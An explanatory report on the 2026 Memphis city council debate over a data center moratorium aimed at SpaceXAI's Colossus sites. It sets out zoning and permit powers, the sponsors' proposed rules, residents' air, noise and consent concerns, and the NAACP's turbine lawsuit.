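# The August 2026 debate over a one-year data center moratorium in Memphis: who took which position, and what rules they wanted

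## How SpaceXAI came to Memphis and who decides what gets built there

In August 2026 the city council of Memphis, Tennessee, took up an ordinance to impose a one-year moratorium, or temporary legal stop, on approving new data centers. A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. The data centers that prompted the ordinance belong to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which trains and runs the chatbot Grok. When its first Memphis facility opened, the city had no real regulations for data centers, according to Word In Black, a news outlet that covers Black communities. The ordinance's sponsors wanted a year to write some. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the business association that had helped bring Musk to the city, asked the council to vote no. All thirteen members voted yes in the first vote, but by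 October 20 the council was split. A longer pause failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council adopted one of 135 days, as reported in West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*.

The company arrived in 2024 under the name xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026, and the name SpaceXAI dates from that July. (In October it changed its name again, to SpaceXSI, which is why some coverage of the final votes has that spelling.)

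### The Electrolux plant

Most people in Memphis first heard of the project on June 5, 2024, when Ted Townsend, the chamber's chief executive, announced at a press conference that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city several times larger than any that existed. Townsend would not say where, citing "global security concerns." Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the councilwoman whose district contains the site, learned of it from the evening news. Other council members had found out that day or the night before, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). The chamber, Mayor Paul Young and representatives of the utilities already knew, and officials at the local utility had signed nondisclosure agreements.

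Construction had been under way for a month or more when the council heard about the project. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), part of a research group's directory of large data centers, dates the start to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. Musk's account roughly fits that date. He said the machine, which he named Colossus, took 122 days from start to finish and came online over Labor Day weekend, which puts the start around the beginning of May.

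xAI built quickly by reusing an old building. Musk has said that his company looked for a vacant factory after hearing that a new data center could take up to two years. It found a former Electrolux appliance plant in an industrial park in southwest Memphis, with 785,000 square feet of space on 217 acres and heavy power lines already in place. About a mile away is Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood that formerly enslaved people founded in the 1860s and named for the railroad boxcars they used to build their houses. The area already had a steel mill, an oil refinery and a gas-fired power plant. That summer, xAI parked gas turbines beside its new data center, starting a dispute with the neighbors that is still going on.

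### What the company had built by August 2026

In August 2026, the Memphis Flyer, a local weekly, counted three SpaceXAI data centers in the Memphis area, while Hardiman's *SpaceXAI could have a lot more data centers this time next year* counted four in the Mid-South. The Flyer's count most likely left out the newest building, which the public had known about for only a few weeks. Of the four, three are inside the Memphis city limits and one is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

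Colossus 1 is in the Electrolux plant. Epoch AI puts its IT power, the electricity used by computing equipment, at 340 megawatts, excluding cooling and other overheads. Colossus 2 is in Whitehaven, a neighborhood on the city's southern edge. The company began clearing land there in February 2025 and probably had the first cluster of processors running by that October. In December 2025 Musk announced the purchase of a third building, an 810,000-square-foot warehouse that he calls Macrohardrr, or sometimes Macroharder, a pun on Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) placed it next to Colossus 2 but on the Mississippi side. *1.2-Gig Musk Data Center Rises in Southhaven, Mississippi* (Stiles, 2026) reported that crews were still installing server racks there in July 2026, with completion due in early 2027.

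Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power across several of these buildings as of mid-June, based on satellite images of the cooling equipment and SpaceX's filings. It projects 1,531 megawatts for early 2027, once another building is finished.

Including Colossus 1, the company had roughly 1,290 megawatts of computing load in the area by the summer of 2026. In 2024 the local utility had expected xAI to need 150 megawatts at full capacity, about as much as 100,000 homes use, according to Michigan Public. The 2026 load was more than eight times the figure the city first heard, and this comparison probably understates the growth because the 2024 figure covered a whole facility, while the 2026 figure leaves out cooling.

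Some of this computing power goes to Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude competes with Grok. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both sites, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

### Why the council never voted on it

Zoning divides a city into districts and lists what an owner may build in each. Planners call a use on that list a by-right use. The owner still needs permits, which staff check against the rules, but no elected body votes on whether the project is a good idea. An owner needs a council vote to build something the zoning does not allow. xAI did not need one because the Electrolux site already had industrial zoning.

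Councilwoman Rhonda Logan said the zoning was the only reason Musk was able to come to Memphis. "He saw the land, he bought the land, he built this facility," she said around the time of the October votes, according to West Kentucky Star. xAI actually rented the plant for its first two years, and a SpaceX affiliate bought it only in May 2026, for $185 million, as CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026) reported from public records. Her point about zoning still holds, because a tenant doesn't need a vote any more than an owner does.

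The company also asked for no tax break. Firms that move to Memphis usually negotiate one, which can cut their property taxes by as much as 75 percent for a set term. Mayor Young presented xAI's choice of the "no-incentive route" as good news for the city, which would collect the full tax. A less noticed effect was that local government had very little to bargain with, since the company wanted nothing from it.

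Hardiman wrote in *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium* that all of Musk's existing data centers in the area are in industrial districts and that the proposed ordinance was unlikely to affect them.

### The fourth data center

In March 2026 the company applied for a permit to build a four-story, 312,000-square-foot building for $659 million. Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026), a trade digest, lists the address as 5414 Tulane Road, beside Colossus 2. The company did not say at the time what the building was for.

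On July 29, Musk replied on X to a user's drone footage of the construction: "To the right is Minihard." He added that Minihard would hold 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, as many as Macroharder, in a denser arrangement. *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (Larkin, 2026) reproduced the post. The Memphis press reported the news on July 30 in *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center* (Hardiman, 2026).

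JB Smiley Jr., one of the ordinance's three sponsors, said he proposed it after learning from social media that SpaceXAI was building a fourth data center on land it already owned. Wittenberg (2026), in *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'*, put Musk's announcement two weeks before the council's first vote on August 18, but the post is dated twenty days before the vote. The permit application had been on file since March, and the trade press had written about it, so council members could have known that something very large was being built on Tulane Road. They could not have learned its purpose from the application, though, and the by-right process did not require anyone to tell them.

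It is unclear how far along Minihard was in August. Hardiman's headline described it as built, but Wittenberg wrote that the company was still building it. The third building in Epoch AI's account of Colossus 2, which is very probably Minihard, had half a roof in mid-June and an estimated completion date of February 2027.

### Who controls what

The city council has 13 members, and a majority must approve an ordinance at three separate votes, called readings, before it becomes law. The council influences data centers mainly through land use, which Logan called the only thing it can act on. The one-year moratorium ordinance would have blocked the building permits and site plans that a by-right project still needs, according to *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (Hardiman, 2026). The council also has some say over how tax revenue is spent, and a separate ordinance sends a quarter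 of the property tax from the company's facilities, up to $100 million, to projects in nearby zip codes.

Mayor Young runs the city's administration but has no vote on the council. He has mostly been the person the company talks to. He knew about Colossus before the council did, and SpaceXAI's president dealt with him and the head of the local utility when the company put off a water-recycling plant it had promised.

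Memphis and Shelby County, which surrounds it, share one set of zoning rules, the Unified Development Code. The county commission approved the code on August 9, 2010, and the city council approved it the next day (Memphis and Shelby County, 2010). Both must also approve any amendments. In April 2012, the Land Use Control Board, a joint planning body, approved a set of amendments after three months of deliberation. This was the first step in what Smart City Memphis, a local blog, called "a rather complicated approval process." The council passed most of the amendments on July 17, but they still needed the county commission's approval because the code applies throughout the county, as a zoning blog noted in *Memphis UDC* (2012). By then the process had taken half a year, although both blogs thought the changes were mostly minor.

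Rezoning a single property is a narrower matter. Memphis City Council's *Ordinance No. 5970*, a 2026 measure that moved a property from a residential to a mixed-use district, records the Land Use Control Board's recommendation, then a report from the planning division, then the council's own review under state law.

*City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board* (Dries, 2026) reports that the purpose of the one-year pause was to develop data center rules as part of the joint code. The council could take up a pause on its own, but if the 2012 procedure still holds, permanent rules in the code would also need the county commission's agreement, which would make a one-year schedule tighter than it seems.

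Memphis gets its electricity and water through Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), which the city owns. By September 2024, MLGW had seven contracts with xAI, covering electricity, water, gas and the use of a gas pipeline, and had approved 50 megawatts of power. xAI needed approval for another 100 megawatts from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power producer that supplies MLGW. Memphis voted to join TVA in 1934 and became its largest customer, but the city council has no vote in TVA's decisions.

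A company that makes its own electricity does not have to wait for either utility, but it may need an air permit. In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department issues those permits. In 2024 the department told reporters that it regulated gas-burning generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and it referred the reporters to the federal Environmental Protection Agency. The EPA said it had not issued any permits either and was looking into the matter. xAI applied for a county permit for 15 turbines on January 3, 2025, and the department granted it on July 2. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, gives both dates in a letter to Musk that cites the permit by number.

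None of these local bodies has authority over the company's largest power source, the turbines that feed Colossus 2. The turbines are in Southaven, where Mississippi's environmental regulator decides on permits, and by July 2026 they had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Scientific American. The company can also put new buildings across the state line. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) reports that Southaven's mayor and aldermen approved the design of another SpaceXAI facility, of roughly 660,000 square feet, on September 1, the day the Memphis ordinance came up for its second reading. Charlie Hoots, the one alderman who voted against it, said he wished Southaven had its own data center ordinance.

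### Timeline, 2024 to October 20, 2026

- April 24, 2024: Construction starts at the former Electrolux plant.
- June 5, 2024: The Greater Memphis Chamber announces xAI's arrival.
- Labor Day weekend, 2024: Colossus 1 comes online.
- January 3, 2025: xAI applies for a county air permit for 15 gas turbines.
- February 28, 2025: Satellite images show land clearing at the Colossus 2 site.
- July 2, 2025: The Shelby County Health Department issues the permit.
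- December 30, 2025: Musk announces the purchase of the Southaven building.
- February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- March 2026: The company seeks a building permit for 5414 Tulane Road.
- May 2026: A SpaceX affiliate buys the Electrolux plant.
- July 29, 2026: Musk names the Tulane Road building as Minihard, a new data center.
- August 18, 2026: The one-year ordinance passes its first reading, 13–0.
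- September 1, 2026: The ordinance comes up for its second reading.
- October 6, 2026: The council votes 7–5 to put off its decision to October 20, Baxtel reported.
- October 20, 2026: The longer pause fails, 6–6. Its length is one year in CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* and 18 months in West Kentucky Star. The council passes the 135-day pause, 7–5.

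## The sponsors' ordinance and the siting rules they wanted to write

Three council members sponsored the one-year ordinance. Every account names Jana Swearengen-Washington, the council's chair, and JB Smiley Jr., a former chair. The third was almost certainly Jerri Green, who was also the Democratic candidate for governor. The Memphis Flyer and Word In Black both listed her once the ordinance was out. On August 17, the day before the first vote, when few details of the proposal were available, the Flyer had named Yolanda Cooper-Sutton instead. *Pass Memphis's Data Center Moratorium Now*, a Change.org petition created the same day, also names Cooper-Sutton, but it probably isn't independent evidence because it shares a quotation and a list of Tennessee counties with the Flyer's article.

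Cooper-Sutton would have been a natural sponsor. At a committee meeting in 2025, she told Brent Mayo, xAI's representative, that Musk "does not do good business," and Smiley cut her microphone for getting personal. Cooper-Sutton cast the only vote that day against selling land to xAI for a wastewater plant. By September 1, 2026, she was working on data center rules with Erika Sugarmon, a Shelby County commissioner. She said the council had told her she couldn't move forward with the rules, according to the Memphis Flyer.

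### Why they wanted a pause

A year after he cut that microphone, Smiley was complaining about the company himself, mainly because nobody had told the council about the fourth data center. Residents had not known either, he said on August 18, as Wittenberg reported. He thought the people pushing data centers owed the council more respect. He also spoke of the council's own duty, saying, "We can't say we represent people if we're not doing our job."

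If the city lifted the moratorium after a year without changing the by-right process, the council could again learn of a new project through social media. Smiley's complaint therefore supports permanent rules, which he also argued for. He said Memphis had no rules on how close a data center could be to schools and neighborhoods, on noise, or on what a developer should invest in the community.

Swearengen-Washington stressed that the measure was a pause, not a ban, and said it "does give us time and a voice" without rejecting economic development. She wanted a full review of noise, environmental impact and the strain on infrastructure. She also wanted community benefit arrangements, training programs and hiring commitments, which are harder to write into a zoning code than a noise limit.

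### What the ordinance would have stopped

*Memphis Moves Forward on Proposed 12-Month Data Center Moratorium*, a 512 Pixels blog post from the evening of the first vote, quotes the start of the ordinance's title. According to the quoted text, the city would temporarily stop accepting, processing, approving and issuing permits for zoning, land use, building and related infrastructure.

Those four verbs cover every stage of a permit. The city accepts an application, staff process it, someone with authority approves it, and the city issues the permit. Freezing only the last step would let developers file during the year and wait for the pause to end. Freezing all four keeps them from filing at all. Read literally, the ordinance also halts applications that staff already have.

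Hardiman, who worked from a copy of the ordinance, described its reach more narrowly in *Council committee passes data center pause*, as covering building permits and site plans for new data centers. A site plan is a drawing of where the buildings, driveways, drains and equipment will go on a lot. These were the approvals that mattered in practice, because even a by-right project needs them. The pause would not have covered air permits for gas turbines, which the county issues.

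The August coverage consistently describes a one-year moratorium. *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026) gives the length of the measure that failed in October as 18 months. An amendment between the readings could explain the difference, although CBS News was still calling it a one-year moratorium on the night of the vote.

A year was a normal length for a pause in Tennessee. Tennessee Lookout's *Local Tennessee officials are putting data center plans on ice* (2026) reported that two rural areas southeast of Nashville had paused development for at least that long, and in July the mayor of Knoxville asked for a one-year pause. Nashville planned a shorter one. *Data Center Moratorium and Zoning Framework* (Cortese, 2026), an email from a Nashville council member, describes a pause that would end on November 1, 2026, or when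 new rules took effect. Nashville could set a date five months away because another member was introducing the zoning rules at the same meeting. In Memphis, the sponsors proposed the moratorium first, and members began presenting draft rules only at the second reading, on September 1.

### The definition of a data center

The ordinance's definition of a data center covers any "building, structure, campus, or facility" designed mainly to house, run or maintain computer servers. It also covers places for data storage, networking or telecommunications equipment, and other electronics that process, transmit or store digital information. Cooling systems, backup generators, substations and batteries count as part of the data center they serve. The definition sets no minimum size, whether measured by floor area, number of servers or amount of electricity.

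If a Memphis hospital wanted to put up a small building for the servers that hold its patient records, the pause would apply, because the building's main purpose is to house servers. A server room on the third floor of the hospital itself would be exempt, since the hospital's main purpose is treating patients. But the definition lists four kinds of place, including a campus, and has no rule for choosing among them. An official could therefore classify the whole hospital campus, decide that it isn't a data center, and allow the server building.

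City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026) describes a pause in the Ohio city that mostly avoids the problem because it covers only standalone, principal-use data centers. In zoning, a property's principal use is its main purpose, and a hospital's server building would normally be an accessory to the hospital.

A new telephone exchange is an easier case. It fits the definition because a modern exchange is a building full of networking and telecommunications equipment that transmits digital information. An official who read the definition literally might even include a cell tower, as a "structure" for operating telecommunications infrastructure. Probably nobody wanted the definition to cover telephone exchanges, since nothing the sponsors said in August suggests that they were worried about phone service.

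Other places have tried to prevent this by setting a minimum size. A draft ordinance from Savannah, Georgia, covers data centers with an electrical capacity of 10 megawatts or more. City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes a pause on "large" data centers only. Baltimore's bill also had a 10-megawatt minimum, but some officials still feared it would cover unrelated projects, according to WCBM's *Baltimore City Council considers data center moratorium*. In Memphis, a 10-megawatt minimum would have exempted very little that the sponsors wanted to cover. Colossus 1 alone has a computing load 34 times that size, while a hospital's server building or a telephone exchange would very likely fall below the minimum.

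An expansion inside Colossus 2 might also need a new permit, for example to add a row of servers and its cooling. The pause was for new data centers, and Wittenberg reported that it would not apply to the company's existing ones. Extra equipment in a hall that already houses servers looks like part of an existing data center, so the permit would probably be approved. A new building on the same land is a much harder case, because it is a new "building," which the pause would cover, but also part of an existing "campus," which the pause would not cover. The sponsors seem to have wanted some control over such projects, since council members described the measure as a way to regulate expansions on their own terms. Cleveland's pause expressly applies to expansions, but the Memphis definition has no such wording, and a dispute over it would probably have gone to court.

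Minihard, the fourth SpaceXAI site, raises the same difficulty because it stands next to Colossus 2. It also already had half a roof in satellite images from mid-June, so the city had presumably issued the main building permit long before August. A moratorium on issuing permits wouldn't have canceled that one, but it could have held up any later permits the company still needed for electrical work or a substation.

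Swearengen-Washington said the pause would let the city analyze the fourth data center's environmental impact, Word In Black reported. The city could have done that analysis, but SpaceXAI could have finished the building in the meantime.

Charlotte, North Carolina's proposed 150-day pause would exempt anyone who had filed a full set of construction plans before it began, as Montes Lara (2026) reported in *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium*. Savannah's draft has a section on vested rights, meaning an owner's right to finish what it lawfully started. Neither the title of the Memphis ordinance nor its definition settles how it would treat projects already under way, and Tennessee law might have protected Minihard whatever the ordinance said.

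### The existing sites

The moratorium would have left SpaceXAI's running data centers alone and probably would not have stopped the one under construction. It offered no immediate relief to Boxtown residents already living with the noise and the turbines. Protect Our Aquifer, a local water group that supported the measure, conceded that it would not "close or reverse" existing facilities.

The existing sites were safe mainly because they already had their building permits. Hardiman connected their safety to their industrial zoning, but that zoning would not have protected a new project. A new building needs a permit, and the ordinance would have stopped the city from issuing one.

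The sponsors would have to answer that the pause was about the next building, which is reasonable given how quickly SpaceXAI had been adding them. But the company can also build in Mississippi, so a Memphis pause could delay a fifth building inside the city without keeping it out of the area. Permanent rules might do more to limit additions to the existing sites, depending on how far state law protects businesses that were legal before a zoning change.

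### Distance, buffers and noise

The one-year moratorium was meant to allow time to write data center rules into the Unified Development Code, Dries reported. In August the sponsors named the subjects they wanted the rules to cover but did not propose distances or decibel limits.

The first step would be to define data centers as a separate use in the zoning code. The code could then allow them by right in some districts, ban them in others, and require a special use permit in the rest. Memphis City Council's *City Council Meeting Agenda* (2026), for July 7, shows how that permit works. The planning staff and the Land Use Control Board recommend approval, with conditions, and the council votes. This change would give the council the vote it never had on Colossus. There is a precedent for amending the code for a single kind of building, since another council agenda lists an amendment about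 jails and detention centers.

Nashville's bill is the obvious Tennessee model. The version introduced in June called for "substantial buffers" between data centers and homes, schools, daycares, parks, houses of worship and zoos, according to Cortese, who gives no distances. By mid-August Nashville's council had enacted rules against data centers near sensitive places such as zoos. It had also rejected a data center planned near the Nashville Zoo and Fisk University, and the developer, DC Blox, had sued the city in federal court, the Memphis Flyer reported.

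A distance rule sets a minimum separation between a data center and the nearest home or school, and staff check it on a map before they approve the site plan. The drafters have to decide where to measure from, because on a site as large as the 217-acre Electrolux property, measuring from the lot line instead of the building could change the result by hundreds of feet. They also have to choose a long enough distance. Boxtown is about a mile from Colossus 1, so a 1,000-foot rule would not have helped its residents, though it might have protected closer homes.

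Planners use "buffer" in a narrower sense, to mean a strip of the developer's own land that must stay free of buildings and usually has trees, a wall or an earth bank. The code would set its width and planting, and the site plan would have to show it. Buffers hide equipment well and can reduce some noise, but they do much less about turbine exhaust.

The code could cap noise at the property line or the nearest home, usually with a lower limit at night. The developer would submit a sound study before getting a permit, and inspectors would measure the noise again once the fans were running. The second measurement matters because a data center can add cooling equipment for years after it opens. Nashville's bill includes noise limits and annual compliance reports, but Cortese gives no decibel figure.

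The bill would prohibit data centers larger than 500,000 square feet, the only number in Cortese's summary. In Memphis, that cap would have ruled out Colossus 1, in its 785,000-square-foot plant, and allowed Minihard, at 312,000 square feet. Yet Musk says Minihard will hold 220,000 processors, as many as the 810,000-square-foot warehouse in Southaven. Floor area is a poor guide to a data center's power use or heat output, and a cap in megawatts would be harder to evade by packing the machines closer together.

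Another Nashville provision would restrict medium and large data centers to industrial land. It would have changed nothing in Memphis, because SpaceXAI built all of its sites there on industrial land. Savannah's draft would prohibit turning warehouses and large industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers. A similar rule in Memphis in 2024 would have kept xAI out of the Electrolux plant.

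### Infrastructure, jobs and money

Swearengen-Washington's infrastructure review could be a condition of the application. The developer would have to state how much electricity and water the completed project would need, and the utility would have to confirm that it can supply them. Nashville's bill calls for water and energy sustainability plans, with a closer public review for larger facilities. Memphis would also need a rule for growth, because SpaceXAI's load had far exceeded the utility's 2024 estimate. A permit could set a maximum load and require the company to return to the council before exceeding it.

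Community investment, training and hiring are harder to write into a zoning code, which regulates land and buildings and can't easily require an employer to hire from a particular zip code. Cities usually get such promises through a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer commits to jobs, money or protections for the people near a project. A developer has a reason to sign one when it needs something from the city, such as a rezoning or a special use permit. SpaceXAI had needed neither a council vote nor a tax break. The special use permit would also help the sponsors get these commitments, because it would give the council something to bargain with.

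Memphis already had an arrangement that looks similar. West Kentucky Star describes an agreement to invest a quarter of the tax revenue from Colossus within five miles of the site. That share came to $3.3 million in fiscal year 2026, and the council was due to vote on how to spend it on the same day as the first reading, August 18. The plan included $1.4 million for home repairs, $500,000 for neighborhood cleanup, $300,000 for dealing with blight and $100,000 for environmental monitoring. Another $20,000 would buy window air conditioners, fans, filters and air purifiers for nearby residents.

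But this is the city's own tax revenue, which the company would owe anyway. It does not commit SpaceXAI to hire or train anyone. A community benefits agreement could, if it had deadlines and penalties. Deadlines would matter because the company had already put off the water-recycling plant it promised Memphis.

### The vote on August 18

The ordinance went through two votes on Tuesday, August 18. A council committee approved it and added it to the agenda of the full council meeting that afternoon. In committee, Councilwoman Janika White asked whether a moratorium could expose the city to lawsuits or to other "potential collateral consequences." The Greater Memphis Chamber had asked for a no vote.

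All thirteen members voted yes on the first reading, but with two more readings to come, a member could vote yes in August to keep the discussion going and still vote no at the end. Hardiman reported that members were pushing back by September 1, and on October 20 six members voted against the longer pause. By then, members were also working on permanent rules. The Daily Memphian's *City Council passes tentative zoning for data centers* describes a zoning ordinance, drawn from three or four members' proposals, that had passed the first of its own three votes.

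## What residents and neighborhood organizers said

At the council's August 18 meeting, members of the public talked mostly about air quality, water and health, and some called for a moratorium, according to Govly's *Memphis City Council* (2026), a meeting summary from a company that tracks government purchasing. The neighborhoods' most prominent advocate was Justin J. Pearson, who lives three miles from Colossus 1, represents Boxtown in the state legislature and was running for Congress.

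Supporters of the pause complained that nobody had asked them about the data centers, that the company's gas turbines were polluting their air, and that it kept building in or near Black neighborhoods. It is hard to know how many people in Memphis agreed. The August 17 online petition had 233 signatures, in a city of more than 600,000. But West Kentucky Star reported that a large crowd came to the council chambers on October 20 to support the longer pause.

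### Consent

Pearson called the ordinance "welcome news" the day before the first vote. "SpaceXAI built a fourth data center right under our noses," he said in a statement to the Memphis Flyer. He said the communities that would bear the consequences had not known about it and had no input.

He was mostly right. The building was probably still unfinished, but the by-right process had given residents no hearing where they could ask what it was for. Zoning law did not require the company to consult anyone.

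Residents had also been surprised by how the first data center got its electricity. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Promise of "The Peace of Plenty"*, the organizer KeShaun Pearson, Justin Pearson's brother, said that people in South Memphis had expected xAI to plug into the city's grid, because other data centers did and the local utility's statements suggested it would. So even residents who followed the news about the supercomputer in 2024 had little reason to expect a field of gas turbines beside it.

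The council was about to spend tax revenue from Colossus on home repairs and air conditioners near the site. *Pass Memphis's Data Center Moratorium Now* argued that this kind of help should come before construction.

With a hearing, people would have learned about Minihard sooner, but the project might still have gone ahead. Mississippi regulators issued the company's state air permit for 41 turbines in Southaven on March 10, 2026, despite public opposition. The NAACP (2026), a national civil rights organization, complained that the permit hearing took place on Election Day, nearly three hours from the people affected. To have the power to refuse a data center, Memphis residents need a vote by officials they elect, which a special use permit would provide.

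In 2026 an xAI spokesperson defended the Southaven project as a source of jobs and lasting growth, and said the company believed in "always doing right when no one is looking," the Mississippi Free Press reported. That defense does not address whether the neighbors should have a say.

### How much power the sites use

In an op-ed for the Commercial Appeal, a Memphis newspaper, Pearson wrote that Colossus 1 "now requires over 300 Megawatts of power to operate." He wrote that the three newer data centers bring the total to 2 gigawatts, enough for a million homes. Word In Black quoted both figures.

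The first is accurate and may be low. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 is 340 megawatts before cooling.

Pearson's figure is reasonable as a forecast, but it is well above what the sites could have used when he wrote in August. Epoch AI's estimates for that summer add up to about 1,290 megawatts. For early 2027, Epoch lists 340 megawatts for Colossus 1 and projects 1,531 for Colossus 2, or 1,871 in all. Those numbers cover only computing equipment. Adding 7 percent for cooling and other overheads would bring the 2027 total to 2,000 megawatts, or 2 gigawatts.

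Pearson's figure of a million homes for 2 gigawatts works out to 2 kilowatts per home, or about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year. A comparison used in 2024, 150 megawatts for 100,000 homes, works out to 1.5 kilowatts per home. At that rate, 2 gigawatts would supply about 1.33 million homes, so Pearson's figure is on the cautious side. He was describing the size of the load, which doesn't show that the company is taking power from a million homes, since much of its electricity comes from its own turbines.

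### The gas turbines and the air permits

In 2025 at least 30 gas turbines surrounded Colossus 1, according to The Daily Memphian's *Colossus*, and residents of Boxtown and nearby Westwood worried about what they were breathing. Neighbors told ProPublica they feared the turbines would add to industrial pollution that already triggered asthma. Gas turbines burn natural gas to generate electricity, and their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, along with fine particles, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde.

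*The Memphis data center moratorium is about putting people first, not corporations* (Scott, 2026), a commentary for the local news site MLK50, begins with a hospital visit to a young cousin during a heat dome. Nitrogen oxides form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, most readily in hot, sunny weather, and ozone can bring on asthma attacks. One family's experience helps explain why the issue felt urgent, though it can't establish a cause.

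Air permits are supposed to deal with this kind of risk before a plant opens. Under the federal Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting national air standards, which must be at least as strict as the federal model. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. Before building a large source of pollution, a company estimates how much it could emit in a year. If it could emit more than a set amount of one pollutant, usually 100 or 250 tons depending on the type of plant, the company needs a permit before construction and must install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP (2026) argued in its complaint that a missing permit has serious public health consequences, because a plant without one can run with weaker controls than the law requires.

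xAI and its regulators thought an exemption applied. In Memphis, local officials treated turbines that stayed for less than a year as "nonroad engines," a category meant for portable machinery. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator similarly told xAI that the Southaven turbines were mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months.

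Lawyers for the NAACP replied that the turbines were a power plant that stayed in place, even though they were on wheels. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to a case summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. "Mobile, temporary, portable, whatever you want to call them, turbines need air permits," said Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center, quoted by DeSoto County News. The EPA later took the same position in a revised rule, saying it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. In response, the law center wrote to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board on behalf of the NAACP and the group Young, Gifted & Green.

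Word In Black (2026) reports that the company installed nearly 70 turbines without first getting air permits. That figure makes sense only if it covers Memphis and Southaven together. The Southaven plant had 27 turbines by the end of 2025 and 46 by May 2026, when Gizmodo reported the latest count from Mississippi's regulator. The county's July 2025 permit for the Memphis site covered 15.

### What the emissions figures show

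The 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP in the case. Earthjustice says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. By October it had raised its estimate for the plant to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The increase is plausible because the plant's capacity had more than tripled since the lawsuit began.

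All of these are estimates of potential emissions, which normally assume that a plant runs at full capacity all year. Permit rules use them because regulators have to decide before the plant opens. Actual emissions would be lower if the company left some turbines idle. The totals also don't directly show how much pollution reaches a particular street, which depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust and the distance from the plant.

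Air monitors near the homes could establish whether the air in Boxtown meets health standards. The environmental monitoring in the city's spending plan was to include air quality. It would be harder to work out how much of any pollution came from SpaceXAI, because there was already other heavy industry nearby. Readings from before the summer of 2024 would help, as would comparing the air upwind and downwind of the turbines.

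Residents say, with good evidence, that the turbines can release a lot of harmful pollution close to where people live. But emissions estimates can't establish that the turbines caused a particular rise in asthma.

### Noise

The noise complaints come mostly from Southaven. Jason Haley, who lives near the turbines, drove three hours to Jackson, Mississippi, in May 2026 to warn its city council about data centers, and he played a recording of the noise he now hears during the day. That month the NAACP told a federal court that members living near the plant were losing sleep and spending less time in their gardens, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*.

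Other residents have filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in a similar position. xAI and SpaceX asked the court to throw out several of the claims, which they said rest on "flawed legal theories," according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. Their argument is about what the residents can sue for, not how loud the plant is.

### The NAACP lawsuit and the Justice Department

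The NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, in federal court in northern Mississippi. They want the court to stop the company from running turbines without a permit and to require the best available pollution controls. They also want civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation.

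The dispute continued after the state issued the permit on March 10, because the company had been running the 27 turbines since 2025. The NAACP and two other groups are also challenging the permit in a separate appeal, which the NAACP (2026) announced on April 9. In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would shut down the turbines while the lawsuit continued.

On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the plant powers a data center important to national security. In support, a Pentagon official said that a version of Grok "provides critical support" to the military and that troops had used it in recent attacks on Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

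xAI made its own request for dismissal. It argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf and that enforcing air standards was mainly a job for the states. It also challenged the constitutionality of citizen suits, the part of the Clean Air Act that lets private groups go to court when they think a polluter is breaking the law.

The company and the government both lost in October. On October 19 the court let the Justice Department join the case but ruled that the department had no power to dismiss a citizen suit on its own. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has that power (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

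On October 30 Judge Debra M. Brown rejected xAI's request too. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that citizen suits are constitutional, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). xAI had argued that it relied on what Mississippi's regulator told it. Brown agreed that the regulator had given the company fair notice of its position, but said the court did not have to follow that position.

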